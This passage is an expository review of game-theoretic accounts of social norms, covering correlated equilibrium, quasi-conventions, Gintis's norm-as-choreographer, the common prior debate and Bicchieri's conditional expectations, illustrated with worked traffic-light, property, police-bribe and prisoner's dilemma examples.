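The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which one driver goes and the other stops. Stopping together is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 2 instead of 1 by going. A rule such as "give way to traffic from the right" picks one of the two equilibria based on a fact that is not in the payoff table, which is who is on the right.

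Real traffic lights still make both drivers stop for a moment between the green phases, since a driver cannot halt the instant the light changes. Let ω₁ be the probability that driver 1 has red while driver 2 has green, and ω₂ the probability that both have red. When driver 1 sees red, the probability that driver 2 also has red is ω₂/(ω₁ + ω₂). If driver 2 obeys the light, driver 1 gets 1 by stopping. By going, he gets 2 if both have red and 0 if driver 2 has green, so stopping is a best reply if

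1 ≥ 2ω₂/(ω₁ + ω₂), which is the same as ω₁ ≥ ω₂.

The all-red phase must therefore be no more likely than the phase in which the other road has green. Suppose that in every minute each road has green for 25 seconds and both have red for the remaining 10. A driver who arrives at a red light assigns probability 10/35 to the other road's light also being red. He expects a payoff of 4/7 from going and 1 from stopping, so he stops. For a convention in Vanderschraaf's sense, the inequality must be strict, because a driver with ω₁ = ω₂ would be indifferent between going and stopping.

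When a driver arrives at a light that is already red, the all-red phase works like card B in chicken, because he does not know that the other driver has also been told to stop. A driver who watches the light change knows that the all-red phase has just begun, so according to the table he should drive on at once. Fines and the risk that someone is still in the crossing give him a reason to stop, but the table includes neither.

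### Quasi-conventions

Vanderschraaf's definition requires people to follow a signal after they have seen it. Skyrms considers the weaker test of a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which people decide beforehand whether to follow the device. Someone who opts out picks one action regardless of the signal, so for player 1 the test is that

Σⱼ Σₖ p(j, k) × [u₁(j, k) − u₁(q, k)] ≥ 0 for every action q.

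This condition is the sum of a player's obedience conditions over all recommendations j. Every correlated equilibrium satisfies it, but so do some distributions in which a gain from obeying one recommendation makes up for a loss from obeying another. If opting out always leads to a strict loss, Skyrms calls the arrangement a quasi-convention.

His example adds a yellow light to the crossing. Driver 1's payoff again comes first.

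| | Driver 2: go | Driver 2: caution | Driver 2: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: go** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 7, 2 |
| **Driver 1: caution** | 1, 3 | 2.1, 2.1 | 6, 2 |
| **Driver 1: stop** | 2, 7 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |

Each time, one of the two drivers gets red, with equal probability, and the other gets green with probability 2/3 or yellow with probability 1/3. A driver who commits to following the lights therefore expects 1/3 × 7 + 1/6 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4.33. If he decides to go every time, he meets a driver who goes with probability 1/3, takes caution with probability 1/6 and stops with probability 1/2, so he expects 0 + 0.5 + 3.5 = 4. He expects 3.68 from taking caution every time and 3 from stopping every time, which Skyrms miscalculates as 2.67, so committing to the lights is his best choice.

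But a driver who sees yellow knows that the other has red and will stop. He gets 6 by being cautious and 7 by going, so he will go. The arrangement is therefore not a correlated equilibrium. This does no harm in the example, because if every yellow became a green, each driver's expected payoff would be 4.5 and obeying the lights would be a strict correlated equilibrium.

Quasi-conventions are more attractive in a game that Skyrms takes from Georgalos and colleagues. Its only Nash equilibrium pays each player 3. No correlated equilibrium pays more, because repeatedly removing actions that are always worse than another leaves each player with one action. A lottery with equal chances of giving the players 5 and 2 or 2 and 5 pays each 3.5 on average. A player who opts out before the draw gets at most 2.5, but after the draw, the player due to get 2 could get 4 by disobeying.

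Skyrms borrows the phrase "strains of commitment" from the philosopher John Rawls to describe this temptation. Rawls argued that people at the bottom of a very unequal society would not honour a social contract that left them there, even if it maximised total welfare. In one of Skyrms's examples, a group draws lots for an unpleasant job. Everyone may be glad to join before the draw, but the loser would rather leave than do the job.

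The philosopher Edward McClennen holds that a rational person makes a plan and sticks to it, though he grants that real people often don't. A society of people who did could live by quasi-conventions, and so could software agents, which carry out whatever their programmers have specified. Skyrms assumes that people are at least roughly rational in the Bayesian sense and value a commitment only when keeping it has the highest expected payoff. Such people stop following a quasi-convention that is not also a correlated equilibrium as soon as one of them gets a recommendation they expect to do better by ignoring. Skyrms therefore concludes that Vanderschraaf's definition is the right one.

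He leaves quasi-conventions a smaller role inside larger conventions. If people who meet repeatedly have a norm of accepting the results of lotteries, the loser may do the unpleasant job because refusing would leave them worse off in the long run. Accepting the result is then the best choice in the larger game, so stability still comes from a strict equilibrium.

### Institutions as rules in equilibrium

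The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala apply correlated equilibrium to institutions such as property and money. Some social scientists define institutions as rules and others as equilibria, and Hindriks and Guala think each definition needs the other. A rule doesn't guide behavior if nobody has a reason to follow it, and an equilibrium by itself doesn't show how people know what to do. They therefore define institutions as rules in equilibrium. In their account, an institution is a correlated equilibrium in a situation where others were possible, and its rules specify what people should do in that equilibrium. If two tribes of herders want the same grazing land, a riverbed can serve as the correlating device, with one tribe grazing north of it and the other south.

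Hindriks and Guala use this account to answer John Searle, who holds that institutions rest on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as money. They argue that such rules only introduce a name. "The land north of the river counts as the property of the first tribe" is short for ordinary rules about who may graze there and who must keep off. Searle objected that this leaves out the rights and duties that come with a status. An owner can demand that a trespasser leave, which is more than expecting trespassers to stay away.

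Guala responds by including duties in the payoffs, so that people get less utility from breaking the rule. This explains why someone might keep off the land when nobody is watching, but it assumes that duties change what people want. A strong enough sense of duty would then make them comply whatever they expected others to do. Lahno doubts that payoffs can represent duties at all. He thinks models of rational choice can represent beliefs about what is the case but not beliefs about what should be.

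## What does Gintis mean by calling a norm a choreographer?

The economist Herbert Gintis made correlated equilibrium the core of a general theory of social norms, which he set out in his book *The Bounds of Reason* (2009) and, more briefly, in *Social norms as choreography* (2010). He calls a norm a choreographer because, in his theory, people who share a norm coordinate as dancers do. Dancers keep in step because each knows the same choreography and expects the others to follow it.

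Gintis names Lewis, Sugden, Bicchieri, Binmore and the political theorist Michael Taylor as predecessors who treated norms as Nash equilibria. He thinks their idea fits several important situations, but not most. His article does not mention Vanderschraaf, who had tied conventions to correlated equilibrium in 1995 and later reviewed *The Bounds of Reason* (Vanderschraaf 2011). Gintis adds to Vanderschraaf's definition by describing what people must be like for a norm to work. They must share a common prior, which he traces to their culture, and they sometimes need a moral motive as well.

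### An extra player

Gintis imagines a town whose streets form a grid. Without a norm, two cars that meet at a corner both stop and wait for each other. A rule letting whoever arrives first go ahead gets them moving. In heavy traffic this rule makes everyone stop at every corner, so the town might give north–south drivers the right of way. East–west drivers may then never get across. Traffic lights solve both problems.

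Gintis models the lights by adding a player, the choreographer, to the game. The choreographer observes some state of the world, such as the time since the lights last changed, and sends opposite signals to the two roads. Obeying the lights is then a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, as it was for Lewis. Many different choreographers are possible. For example, one that also measured the traffic could give the busier road a longer green. Gintis concludes that life under social norms can be much richer than the simple games that underlie it.

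The choreographer is a player only in a formal sense, since it has no payoffs. In Gintis's formal definition, Nature, game theorists' name for chance, moves first. In *Homo Socialis*, a proposal for a mathematical core for sociology, Gintis and Helbing (2015) reject the idea, suggested by the word "choreographer," that a person is in charge. They hold that people generally do not follow a norm they consider illegitimate, whatever the penalties, and that norms change through collective action. One of their examples is the role of secretary, which once included making coffee and running personal errands for the boss. Feminist campaigns can remove those duties and leave others, such as preparing documents, in place. The choreographer is therefore a product of the society it coordinates, and a full explanation of a norm would have to include how people came to have it.

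### Who arrived first

Gintis's main example is property. Two people want the same territory, worth v, and each can fight or yield. Biologists call these the hawk and dove strategies. If both fight, each is equally likely to win v or to suffer an injury that costs w, so each expects (v − w)/2. If only one fights, that person gets v and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each expects v/2. With a territory worth 4 and an injury that costs 6, the payoffs are:

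| | Person 2: fight | Person 2: yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Person 1: fight** | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **Person 1: yield** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Because the two are strangers and neither knows who is "person 1" and who is "person 2", Gintis considers only equilibria in which both use the same strategy. There is just one. If the other person fights with probability a, the expected payoff is 4 − 5a from fighting and 2 − 2a from yielding. These are equal when a = 2/3, and each person then expects 0.67. Both fight with probability 4/9, and the expected loss from injuries is two-thirds of the territory's value. In general the lost share is v/w, so almost all the value is lost when the harm from an injury (w) is only slightly greater than the value of the territory (v).

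Now suppose that both people can see who arrived first. Under the norm, the first to arrive fights and the second yields. Gintis adds this plan, which he calls the property strategy, as a third option. If each person is equally likely to arrive first, the payoffs to the person choosing the row are:

| | Other always fights | Other always yields | Other follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always fight** | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
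| **Always yield** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Follow the rule** | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

When both follow the rule, each gets 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2. A lone hawk among rule-followers gets 4 when he arrives first but −1 when he arrives second, because the other person fights, so he averages 1.5. A lone dove gets 2 when she arrives first, because she shares the territory, and nothing when she arrives second, so she averages 1. Following the rule is therefore strictly the best reply to others who follow it. It remains best after people learn their roles, because the first to arrive would get 2 instead of 4 by yielding, and the second would get −1 instead of 0 by fighting.

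No outcome of this game gives the two people a combined payoff above 4, so no device can raise their average above 2. Gintis connects the result to the defence of property rights in classical political economy and also applies the model to territorial animals. Efficiency here means only that nobody gets hurt. The average of 2 depends on each person arriving first half the time. If one family always arrived first, it would get 4 and everyone else would get nothing. The rule would still be stable, because a newcomer would lose by fighting.

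The model also does not explain why ownership should go to the first to arrive. The opposite rule, in which the newcomer always fights and the first to arrive always yields, would be just as stable, because the payoffs would be the same with the roles exchanged. People also don't have to use the signal. If everyone ignores the order of arrival and fights with probability 2/3, as in the original equilibrium, a person who follows the rule expects 2/3 × (−0.5) + 1/3 × 3 = 0.67, which is no better than ignoring it. The old equilibrium therefore survives in the enlarged game, and the order of arrival becomes a norm only when people expect others to act on it.

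### New signals, old outcomes

The property rule selects between two Nash equilibria that the original two-strategy game already has: person 1 fights and person 2 yields, or the reverse. Arrival order is a public signal that determines which equilibrium they play, so their average payoffs are averages of Nash payoffs, as with Adam and Berta's coin.

Gintis can reply that strangers could not have used either equilibrium without the signal. In both equilibria, one person plays hawk and the other dove, and the original game gives them no way to assign these roles. The order of arrival assigns them, which raises each person's average payoff to 2, from 0.67 in the only equilibrium that treats the two alike. But Lewis and Sugden, whom Gintis wants to go beyond, had already explained customs of this sort as a choice among Nash equilibria.

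His claim about traffic lights is harder to defend. He writes that for a wide range of payoffs, the only Nash equilibrium of the original crossing game is for both cars to stop, so the lights create an equilibrium unlike any in the original game. But his lights always show opposite signals, which makes them a public signal, and a public signal only moves players among the Nash equilibria of the original game. If stopping were the only equilibrium, drivers would stop even on green. Gintis also mentions surveillance, which can lead to fines for running a red light, but fines change the payoffs and therefore the game.

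The outcome in Gintis and Helbing's example is also a Nash equilibrium. Two friends agree to have lunch in the city but forget to set a time or place. Every combination of time and place is an equilibrium, and the convention of meeting at noon in the most popular spot selects one of them. Gintis and Helbing call the result a unique correlated equilibrium, but it is unique only in that the convention selects one meeting. Meeting at the station at one o'clock would still be an equilibrium if both friends expected it.

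A choreographer that sends private signals can do more, as Aumann's three cards and the all-red phase of Lahno's traffic light show. So Gintis's definition goes beyond Nash equilibrium, although his own examples do not. How much this matters depends on how many real norms rely on people not knowing what others have been told, which he does not examine.

### Does culture supply the common prior?

Gintis also prefers correlated equilibrium because of what people must know to reach an equilibrium. He argues that rational people can be expected to play a Nash equilibrium only under very restrictive conditions, which hold in few games apart from some very simple ones. By Aumann's theorem, rational players with a common prior play a correlated equilibrium in any game. The argument therefore depends mostly on the common prior, which Gintis says is central to a game-theoretic account of norms.

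The philosophical basis of Bayesian decision theory gives little support to a common prior. Game theorists usually adopt the statistician Leonard Savage's version, which requires each person's probabilities to be consistent but allows two people with the same information to disagree. The economist John Harsanyi thought that fully rational people with the same information could not disagree. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, grants that Harsanyi's view may be plausible for lotteries or for natural events that recur often. He argues that it fails for social events, because the right probability for what Bob will do depends on what Bob believes, which in turn depends on what he thinks Ann believes. Even if there were an ideal method for assigning probabilities, Ann would have reason to use it only if she expected Bob to use it too.

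The assumption also conflicts with how people trade. People with a common prior can disagree only because they have different information. A trader who offers to sell a share reveals that he thinks it is worth less than the price, and the buyer should take this into account before she accepts. Differences of opinion should therefore not lead people with a common prior to trade, yet people routinely trade financial assets on such differences. The economist Stephen Morris reviewed the arguments for common priors in 1995 and, Hédoin reports, found most of them pragmatic. One is that a theory could explain anything if it let people start from any probabilities. Hédoin replies that economists readily let people have different tastes, which gives economists just as much freedom.

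In 1998 Faruk Gul and Aumann disagreed about what a prior is. According to Hédoin, Gul distinguished two readings of Aumann's model. On the first, the players held their priors at a real earlier time, before each of them learned something different. The priors would then be meaningful, but there would be no reason for everyone to have the same ones or to know what the others' were. On the second, the model describes only what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The priors are then just notation for these beliefs, and it is unclear what it means to say that the players have the same one.

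Aumann replied with a model in which people gain information over time. He assumed that people with the same information have the same probabilities, and that people update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Together, these assumptions imply that everybody has a common prior. The model starts at a point when nobody has private information. That point need not ever have existed, and Aumann noted that axiomatic arguments often rely on such imaginary situations.

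Hédoin calls this defence "merely formal and even tautological", because the assumption that people with the same information agree restates the common prior assumption. Aumann also said that there was no evidence or argument that people could knowingly hold different priors, and Hédoin gives betting on sport as a counterexample. Hédoin's objection seems right for norms, because Aumann's reply shows that the common prior assumption is coherent but gives no reason to expect the drivers at a particular crossing to share a prior.

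Gintis looks for that reason outside the theory of rationality. In *The Bounds of Reason*, he wrote that common priors are the product of common culture, and Gintis and Helbing say that norms create them. If everyone in a village grew up seeing newcomers yield, everyone will expect newcomers to yield. This explanation doesn't require a special theory of rational belief, and it can allow for different expectations in different places. But Gintis writes that people who disagree fundamentally about how their society works do not follow a choreographer, and that the conditions for a norm hold fully only in an idealized society at equilibrium. Real norms are contested and only partly in force, and changing from one to another involves collective action and individual heroism that game theory cannot yet explain.

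Hédoin, who had endorsed Gintis's theory in earlier work, shows how culture could fit into the mathematics. Suppose that people hold the same probabilities in every state in which they all belong to one community, and that their membership is common knowledge. They can then ignore all the other states, and Aumann's theorem applies to those that remain. But the model assumes that people agree closely about what everyone will do, and Hédoin admits that it doesn't explain why knowing they belong to the same community should produce that agreement. Common knowledge of membership may also be too much to expect, since it requires some kind of public event, and scholars disagree about whether such events exist.

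Hédoin's solution is to replace the common prior with what he calls symmetric reasoning, which he takes from Lewis's account of common knowledge. A red light leads me to expect the cross traffic to keep moving only if I assume that other drivers draw the same conclusions from lights as I do. Hédoin proves that if people reason alike, and believe that they do, a theorist can represent them as rational players with a common prior, even though none of them held beliefs at an earlier stage. This makes the meaning of the common prior clearer but doesn't explain where the shared way of reasoning comes from, and Hédoin says that its empirical significance still needs to be established.

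Culture explains the common prior only if an observer can identify the culture without looking at the behaviour in question, for example through what parents teach or what people have seen others do. The observer could then predict that people with this upbringing will expect newcomers to yield. If the only evidence for the shared culture is that newcomers do yield, the explanation is circular. Gintis and Helbing say that values pass from one generation to the next mainly through teaching norms to the young, and this mechanism could make the explanation informative. It is better at explaining how expectations persist than why people hold these expectations and not others. In a passage of *The Bounds of Reason* that Lahno quotes, Gintis acknowledges that the theory does not explain why people have common priors or why they choose one equilibrium over another.

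How much agreement a norm needs depends on the signal. With a public signal, people only need to be confident enough that others will comply. They do not have to agree on how often each signal occurs, because everybody sees which one has occurred. In the property game, a newcomer who thinks that the first to arrive will yield with probability e expects 2e from yielding and 5e − 1 from fighting, so she yields as long as e is below 1/3. Two newcomers who put e at 5 per cent and 30 per cent will both follow the rule. Gintis points out more generally that some differences between people will not destroy a norm if obeying it is strictly better than disobeying.

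With private signals, people must also have similar views about what others have been told. Hédoin gives a version of chicken in which each player gets 4 if both hold back and nothing if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. A device chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player holds back. Each player expects 3.33, more than the 3 they would get by tossing a coin to decide who pushes ahead. If Ann is told to hold back, she thinks Bob is equally likely to hold back or push ahead, and she expects 2.5 whatever she does. If she thinks he is even slightly more likely to hold back, she does better to push ahead. Aumann's three-card example allows more disagreement, but in both games the plan works only if people roughly agree on the odds. They don't need to agree on the odds when the signal is the order of arrival,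 which both can see. Gintis's theory relies most on a common prior where it goes beyond Nash equilibrium.

Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, rejects Aumann's theorem. He argues that players who know each other's strategies may choose in response to each other, whereas Aumann treats their choices as independent. If he is right, rational people need not play a correlated equilibrium, and could even cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The objection is weaker for norms among strangers, who usually cannot make their choices depend on each other's.

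### What the choreographer does not know

Gintis also requires the choreographer to be "omniscient", meaning that it has at least as much information as every player. If a driver at a red light has an injured passenger, the light does not respond to the injury, and "stop" may no longer be the driver's best choice. Information about other people's signals can cause the same problem, as it would with the three cards.

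For such cases Gintis assumes that people care about following the norm itself. On this view, morality means "doing the right thing even if no one is looking". He divides each person's payoff into a public part and a private part, and the choreographer's instructions depend only on the public part. A person has a normative predisposition of strength α if they prefer to follow the norm whenever no other action would gain them more than α. If the private part can never add more than α to the gain from disobeying, they always obey. Gintis believes that many people have evolved a strong predisposition of this kind through the joint evolution of genes and culture.

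Gintis's example is a police force whose officers are supposed to report every criminal they catch. An officer receives a reward r for an accurate report, but reporting has a cost f that varies from case to case and may be high if the criminal offers a bribe or belongs to the officer's ethnic group. An officer who cares only about personal gain reports the crime only if f is no greater than r. If all officers have internalized a culture of honesty with strength α, an officer reports whenever f is less than r + α.

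Suppose the reward r is 10 and an ordinary report costs 4 in time and trouble. A criminal who offers a bribe of 18 raises the cost of reporting him to 22. An officer without a sense of duty lets him go, but one with an α of 15 accepts costs of up to 25 and reports him. A bribe of 30 would raise the cost to 34 and corrupt that officer too. Gintis's result requires that the cost stay below r + α with probability one for every officer, so the norm of reporting every criminal fails if even a few criminals can pay enough.

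More information would not make these officers honest, although Gintis presents the predisposition as a remedy for the choreographer's ignorance. If a choreographer knew about every bribe but could only issue instructions that officers without a sense of duty would want to obey, it would have to tell them to release every criminal who offered more than 6. The norm requires sacrifice because it conflicts with the officers' interests, and it would still do so if everybody knew everything. Similarly, the prisoner's dilemma contains no hidden information, yet no choreographer can make cooperation an equilibrium in it. The choreographer's ignorance does rule out another remedy, which is to match the reward to each temptation.

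Gintis and Helbing give a broader list of reasons why social roles need moral commitment. Besides private temptation, they include the difficulty of judging how well a teacher or doctor is working, and the possibility that employing committed doctors costs less than paying selfish ones enough to behave well. They also treat moral values as something people weigh against other concerns, not as absolute constraints, because people break almost every norm under some conditions. The limit α expresses the same idea.

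A weaker predisposition is enough in Gintis's helping game. In each period one person is needy and another can help, which lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the needy person's by a larger amount b. The needy person is the giver in the next period. If everyone's history is common knowledge and people care enough about the future, they can keep helping going by refusing to help anyone who has wrongly refused others. This fails if givers know only whether the needy person helped last time. Suppose Bob refused to help Carole. Alice cannot tell whether he was punishing Carole for an earlier refusal or being selfish, so she must treat him the same way in both cases. Bob then gains nothing by making his choice depend on Carole's record. Helping earns no reward, so nobody helps.

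Help can return if givers help everyone who helped last time and help the others with probability 1 − c/b. If the cost of helping, c, is 1 and the benefit of being helped, b, is 3, that probability is 2/3. Helping then costs 1 now and brings 3 later, a net gain of 2. Refusing costs nothing and brings 3 with probability 2/3, which is also worth 2 on average. Everyone helping in every period is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But because people are indifferent between helping and refusing, they have no reason to follow a choreographer's instructions. With the slightest predisposition to follow norms, however, they will do as they are told, even when told to refuse. If they would rather help friends or members of their own religion, the predisposition has to be stronger than that preference.

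In the helping game, a normative predisposition only has to break ties, but in the police force it must outweigh the officer's own interests. Evidence for the first kind of predisposition, such as a general habit among people of doing as they are told when they have nothing to lose, would not support the second.

### Does the predisposition fit rational choice?

Lahno objects that a normative predisposition is inconsistent with the standard assumptions of instrumental rationality, on which an action is rational if it best achieves a person's goals. Rational individuals in this sense are opportunists who take every chance to improve their situation, and a norm can restrain them only if it affects what they stand to gain. The honest officer turns down a bribe that would leave him better off, only because the rules forbid it. If he does so out of a sense of obligation, Lahno thinks, the theory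 relies on something that rational choice cannot explain.

Gintis would answer that rationality requires only consistent preferences, which may include a preference for honesty. A theorist can add α to the officer's payoff for reporting, and the officer then maximises his payoff like anybody else. Lahno partly accepts this, since he says that a bad conscience can enter the payoffs and then works as an ordinary goal. Much of the dispute is therefore about how broadly to define "rational choice", and the rest is about evidence. If the only evidence of a strong predisposition is that officers are honest, the predisposition doesn't explain their honesty. It would explain it if researchers could estimate α from the bribes that officers turn down in some cases and use it to predict what they will do in others.

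Lahno also objects that Gintis uses the predisposition only to explain why people obey when doing so requires some sacrifice. Gintis does not use it to explain why people expect others to follow one equilibrium and not another, which is where his theory most needs help. Each person has a reason to follow a norm only if the others will, and the others are in the same position. If everyone knew that enough people felt bound by the norm whatever happened, the rest would have a reason to follow it out of self-interest.

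In the property game, a norm might need only a minority of such people. Someone who has arrived first does best to fight unless he thinks the newcomer will fight with a probability above 2/3. Suppose everyone knows that slightly more than a third of newcomers feel bound to yield. Every first arrival then does best to fight, and since the other newcomers can work this out, they do best to yield. If the same number of first arrivals felt bound to yield instead, newcomers would do best to fight, and the opposite rule would take hold. A minority's moral commitments could thus fix everyone's expectations and settle which equilibrium a society plays. This would fill the gap that Gintis acknowledged, but it would raise the question of where those commitments come from.

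The predisposition depends on the cost of obeying and not on what other people do, which has an odd consequence in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a person with an α of 1.5 who lives under a norm of cooperation will cooperate if he expects the other player to defect, because breaking the norm would gain him only 1. If he expects the other player to cooperate, he will defect, because breaking the norm would gain him 2. With an α above 2, he cooperates whatever he expects. One would expect a person who cares about a norm of cooperation to be more willing to follow it when others do, and Bicchieri makes this dependence on other people part of the preference itself.

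## What do Bicchieri's conditional expectations add?

Bicchieri holds that people want to follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect the same of them. Under a norm of cooperation, someone with both expectations will prefer to cooperate, but if she loses either one, she goes back to pursuing her own interests. This reverses the odd result for Gintis's moderately dutiful player, who cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. Bicchieri set out the theory in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), beginning with the chapter *The Rules We Live By*.

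### When a norm exists

Bicchieri's definition applies to mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of the population meets two conditions:

1. they know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type;
2. they prefer to follow it in such situations, provided that they have both empirical expectations (they believe that enough people follow the rule) and normative expectations (they believe that enough people expect them to follow it).

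These expectations are enough to make some people comply. Others will comply only if they also believe that the people who expect them to comply want them to do so and may reward or punish them.

The population follows the norm if enough of these people actually have the expectations. A norm can therefore exist when nobody follows it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people described by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They mended their roofs at night so nobody could offer help they would have to repay, and hunted alone and in secret so they would not have to share the catch. They were avoiding situations where a norm of reciprocity applied, which makes sense only if they knew the norm. Gilbert's circle of friends, who ought to send thank-you notes but hardly ever do, can also have a norm in this sense, as long as enough of them would send notes if they thought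 the others did.

Unlike Lewis and Vanderschraaf, Bicchieri does not require common knowledge of how many people comply. Each person has their own threshold and complies if they believe that at least that many people do. They may be wrong about the number. In the early 1970s, all the landlords in an Oregon survey said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Mistakes like this can sustain an unpopular norm. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but see other women's veils as a sign of religious conviction. Each wears one because she thinks the others expect it, and believes she is the only one who objects.

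Lahno points out that Bicchieri's normative expectations are still beliefs about facts, in this case about what other people think, so a person can have them without feeling any obligation. Her original definition also covered the belief that others merely predict I will follow a rule, perhaps because they have always seen me do so. Her later publications keep only the stronger reading, on which I believe that others think I ought to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms contrasts her account with that of Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, who require a significant proportion of a group to support a principle and to know that others do. On their account, a rule that nobody privately supports is not a norm. Bicchieri's account better explains how such rules survive, but it explains less about what it is to feel bound by a rule.

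### How a cue brings a rule to mind

People often follow norms without thinking about them. According to Bicchieri, they compare a new situation with similar ones they remember, and the closest match brings to mind a script, a stored sequence of roles and actions such as what customers and waiters do in a restaurant. The cue that prompts the match can be a reminder of the rule, the sight of other people following it, or a resemblance to a situation in which one recently followed it. People deliberate more when they are tempted to break the rule, and they may not discover what their compliance depended on until something goes wrong. For example, a man who always tells the truth may find that everyone around him lies, and realise that he was honest because he expected honesty in return.

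Experimental economists have found that cues can change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. In the United States and several other countries, the most common offers are between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time. *A taste for fairness* (Bicchieri 2005) reviews variations on the game. When experimenters call the players "seller" and "buyer", proposers offer less and responders accept less. Proposers also keep more if they have earned their position by scoring higher on a quiz, although responders do not always agree that this is fair. Responders accept lower offers if they know that a random device chose the offer.

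### The utility function

Bicchieri expresses the effect of a norm as a deduction from a person's material payoff. Person i's utility is

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ × max {πₘ(s₋ⱼ, Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ)) − πₘ(s), 0}.

Here s is the combination of everyone's actions, πᵢ(s) is person i's material payoff, and Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is the action the norm prescribes for person j, given what the others are doing. The difference in the brackets is what person m loses because j breaks the norm. The maximum covers every j to whom the norm applies and every m other than j. Each person therefore subtracts from their material payoff the largest loss that a violation causes to anyone except the violator, multiplied by their own sensitivity to the norm, kᵢ.

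Suppose two people play the ultimatum game with $10 and both think the norm requires an offer of N. A responder who accepts a lower offer x gets utility x − k₂(N − x), so she accepts only if x is more than k₂N/(1 + k₂). If N is $5 and k₂ is 1, she rejects anything below $2.50. Each extra dollar the proposer offers, up to N, costs him a dollar and reduces his deduction by k₁. He therefore offers $5 if k₁ is above 1, and the least he thinks she will accept if k₁ is below 1.

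Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt attribute the same offers to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Bicchieri points out that the two theories give the proposer the same utility function if N is half the money and k₁ is twice the weight he gives to guilt about having more. The ordinary ultimatum game therefore cannot distinguish them. Their explanations differ when the script changes. If the labels "seller" and "buyer" lower N to $3, a responder with a k₂ of 1 accepts anything above $1.50, although her sensitivity to norms has not changed. Fehr and Schmidt would have to say that the labels made her less envious, which their theory does not explain.

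Bicchieri acknowledges a weakness in the function, which implies that people offer slightly less than the fair amount only because they fear rejection. In the dictator game, the other player cannot reject the offer, so the function predicts that the proposer will give either N or nothing. Many proposers do give nothing, but the function cannot explain gifts between nothing and N. Letting N vary also makes it easy to explain any result after the fact, unless researchers can identify the norm without looking at how people play.

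### The prisoner's dilemma with a norm

Bicchieri distinguishes a norm follower from other people who might cooperate by how each ranks the four outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Both cooperate | Only she cooperates | Only she defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrowly self-interested** | 2nd | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| **Benevolent** | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |
| **Purely altruistic** | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
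| **Norm follower** | 1st | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |

The benevolent player would rather be exploited than exploit someone else. The norm follower wants to cooperate with cooperators but would rather defect than be the only one to cooperate.

A simple version of the game shows how the norm works. It keeps the payoffs from the earlier sections, except that a player who defects against a cooperator loses k to guilt or disapproval.

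| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − k |
| **Defect** | 5 − k, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability q, a player expects 3q from cooperating and (5 − k)q + (1 − q) from defecting. Provided that k is above 2, cooperation is at least as good when

q ≥ 1/(k − 1).

If k is 3, a player cooperates if she thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If k is 5, a 25% chance is enough. But if she is sure that the other will defect, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, however large k is, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The norm adds a better equilibrium, mutual cooperation, but players need to expect cooperation to reach it. In an example from the Stanford entry, a large group of thieves moves into an honest community, and people stop expecting honesty from others and no longer see a reason to be honest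 themselves.

Bicchieri's own function differs from this version because a violation also lowers the utility of its victim. Lahno works out the case in which both players have a sensitivity of 1. A defector who exploits a cooperator gets 5 − 3 = 2, as in the simple version with a k of 3, but the cooperator now gets 0 − 3 = −3. Because being exploited is much worse, a player cooperates only if the other will do so with a probability of at least 4/5, compared with 1/2 in the simple version. In general, the threshold under Bicchieri's function is (3k + 1)/(6k − 1), which is always above 1/2, so no one will cooperate with a partner who is more likely than not to defect, however strongly they care about the norm.

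Grose and Paternotte (2013), in *Social Norms: Repeated Interactions, Punishment, and Context Dependence*, distinguish two roles that expectations play in the theory, triggering and strategic. A person must first expect enough compliance to care about the norm at all, which gives her a positive k. She must then judge whether her particular partner is likely enough to cooperate. If she starts to care about the norm only when she expects 70 per cent of people to comply, needing a 50 per cent chance that her partner will cooperate makes no difference to her.

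### Is this a correlated equilibrium?

Bicchieri's definition and utility function do not use correlated equilibrium. The Stanford entry, which she co-wrote, lists her 1993 book among works that define a norm broadly as an equilibrium, and explains the idea with Nash equilibrium. It attributes the account of institutions as correlated equilibria to Guala. Gintis is therefore right to count her among those who use Nash equilibrium, but in her 2006 theory a norm is never an equilibrium of the original mixed-motive game, only of the game that results once the norm has changed what the players want.

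Her account is nevertheless easy to restate in terms of signals. The cue is the signal, the script recommends an action, and the change in payoffs makes that action worthwhile. The payoffs have to change because a signal alone cannot make anyone cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If everybody notices the cue, it is a public signal, and they play one of the two Nash equilibria of the changed game.

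Cues are often easy to miss, and then they work more like private signals. Suppose that each of two players notices a cue with probability 0.8 when it is present. A player who misses it sees an ordinary dilemma and defects. A player who notices it has a k of 3 and puts the probability that the other noticed it too at 0.8. She expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from cooperating and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 from defecting, so she cooperates. If each player noticed the cue with probability only 0.4, she would expect 1.2 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so she would defect even though she had recognised the situation and cared about the norm.

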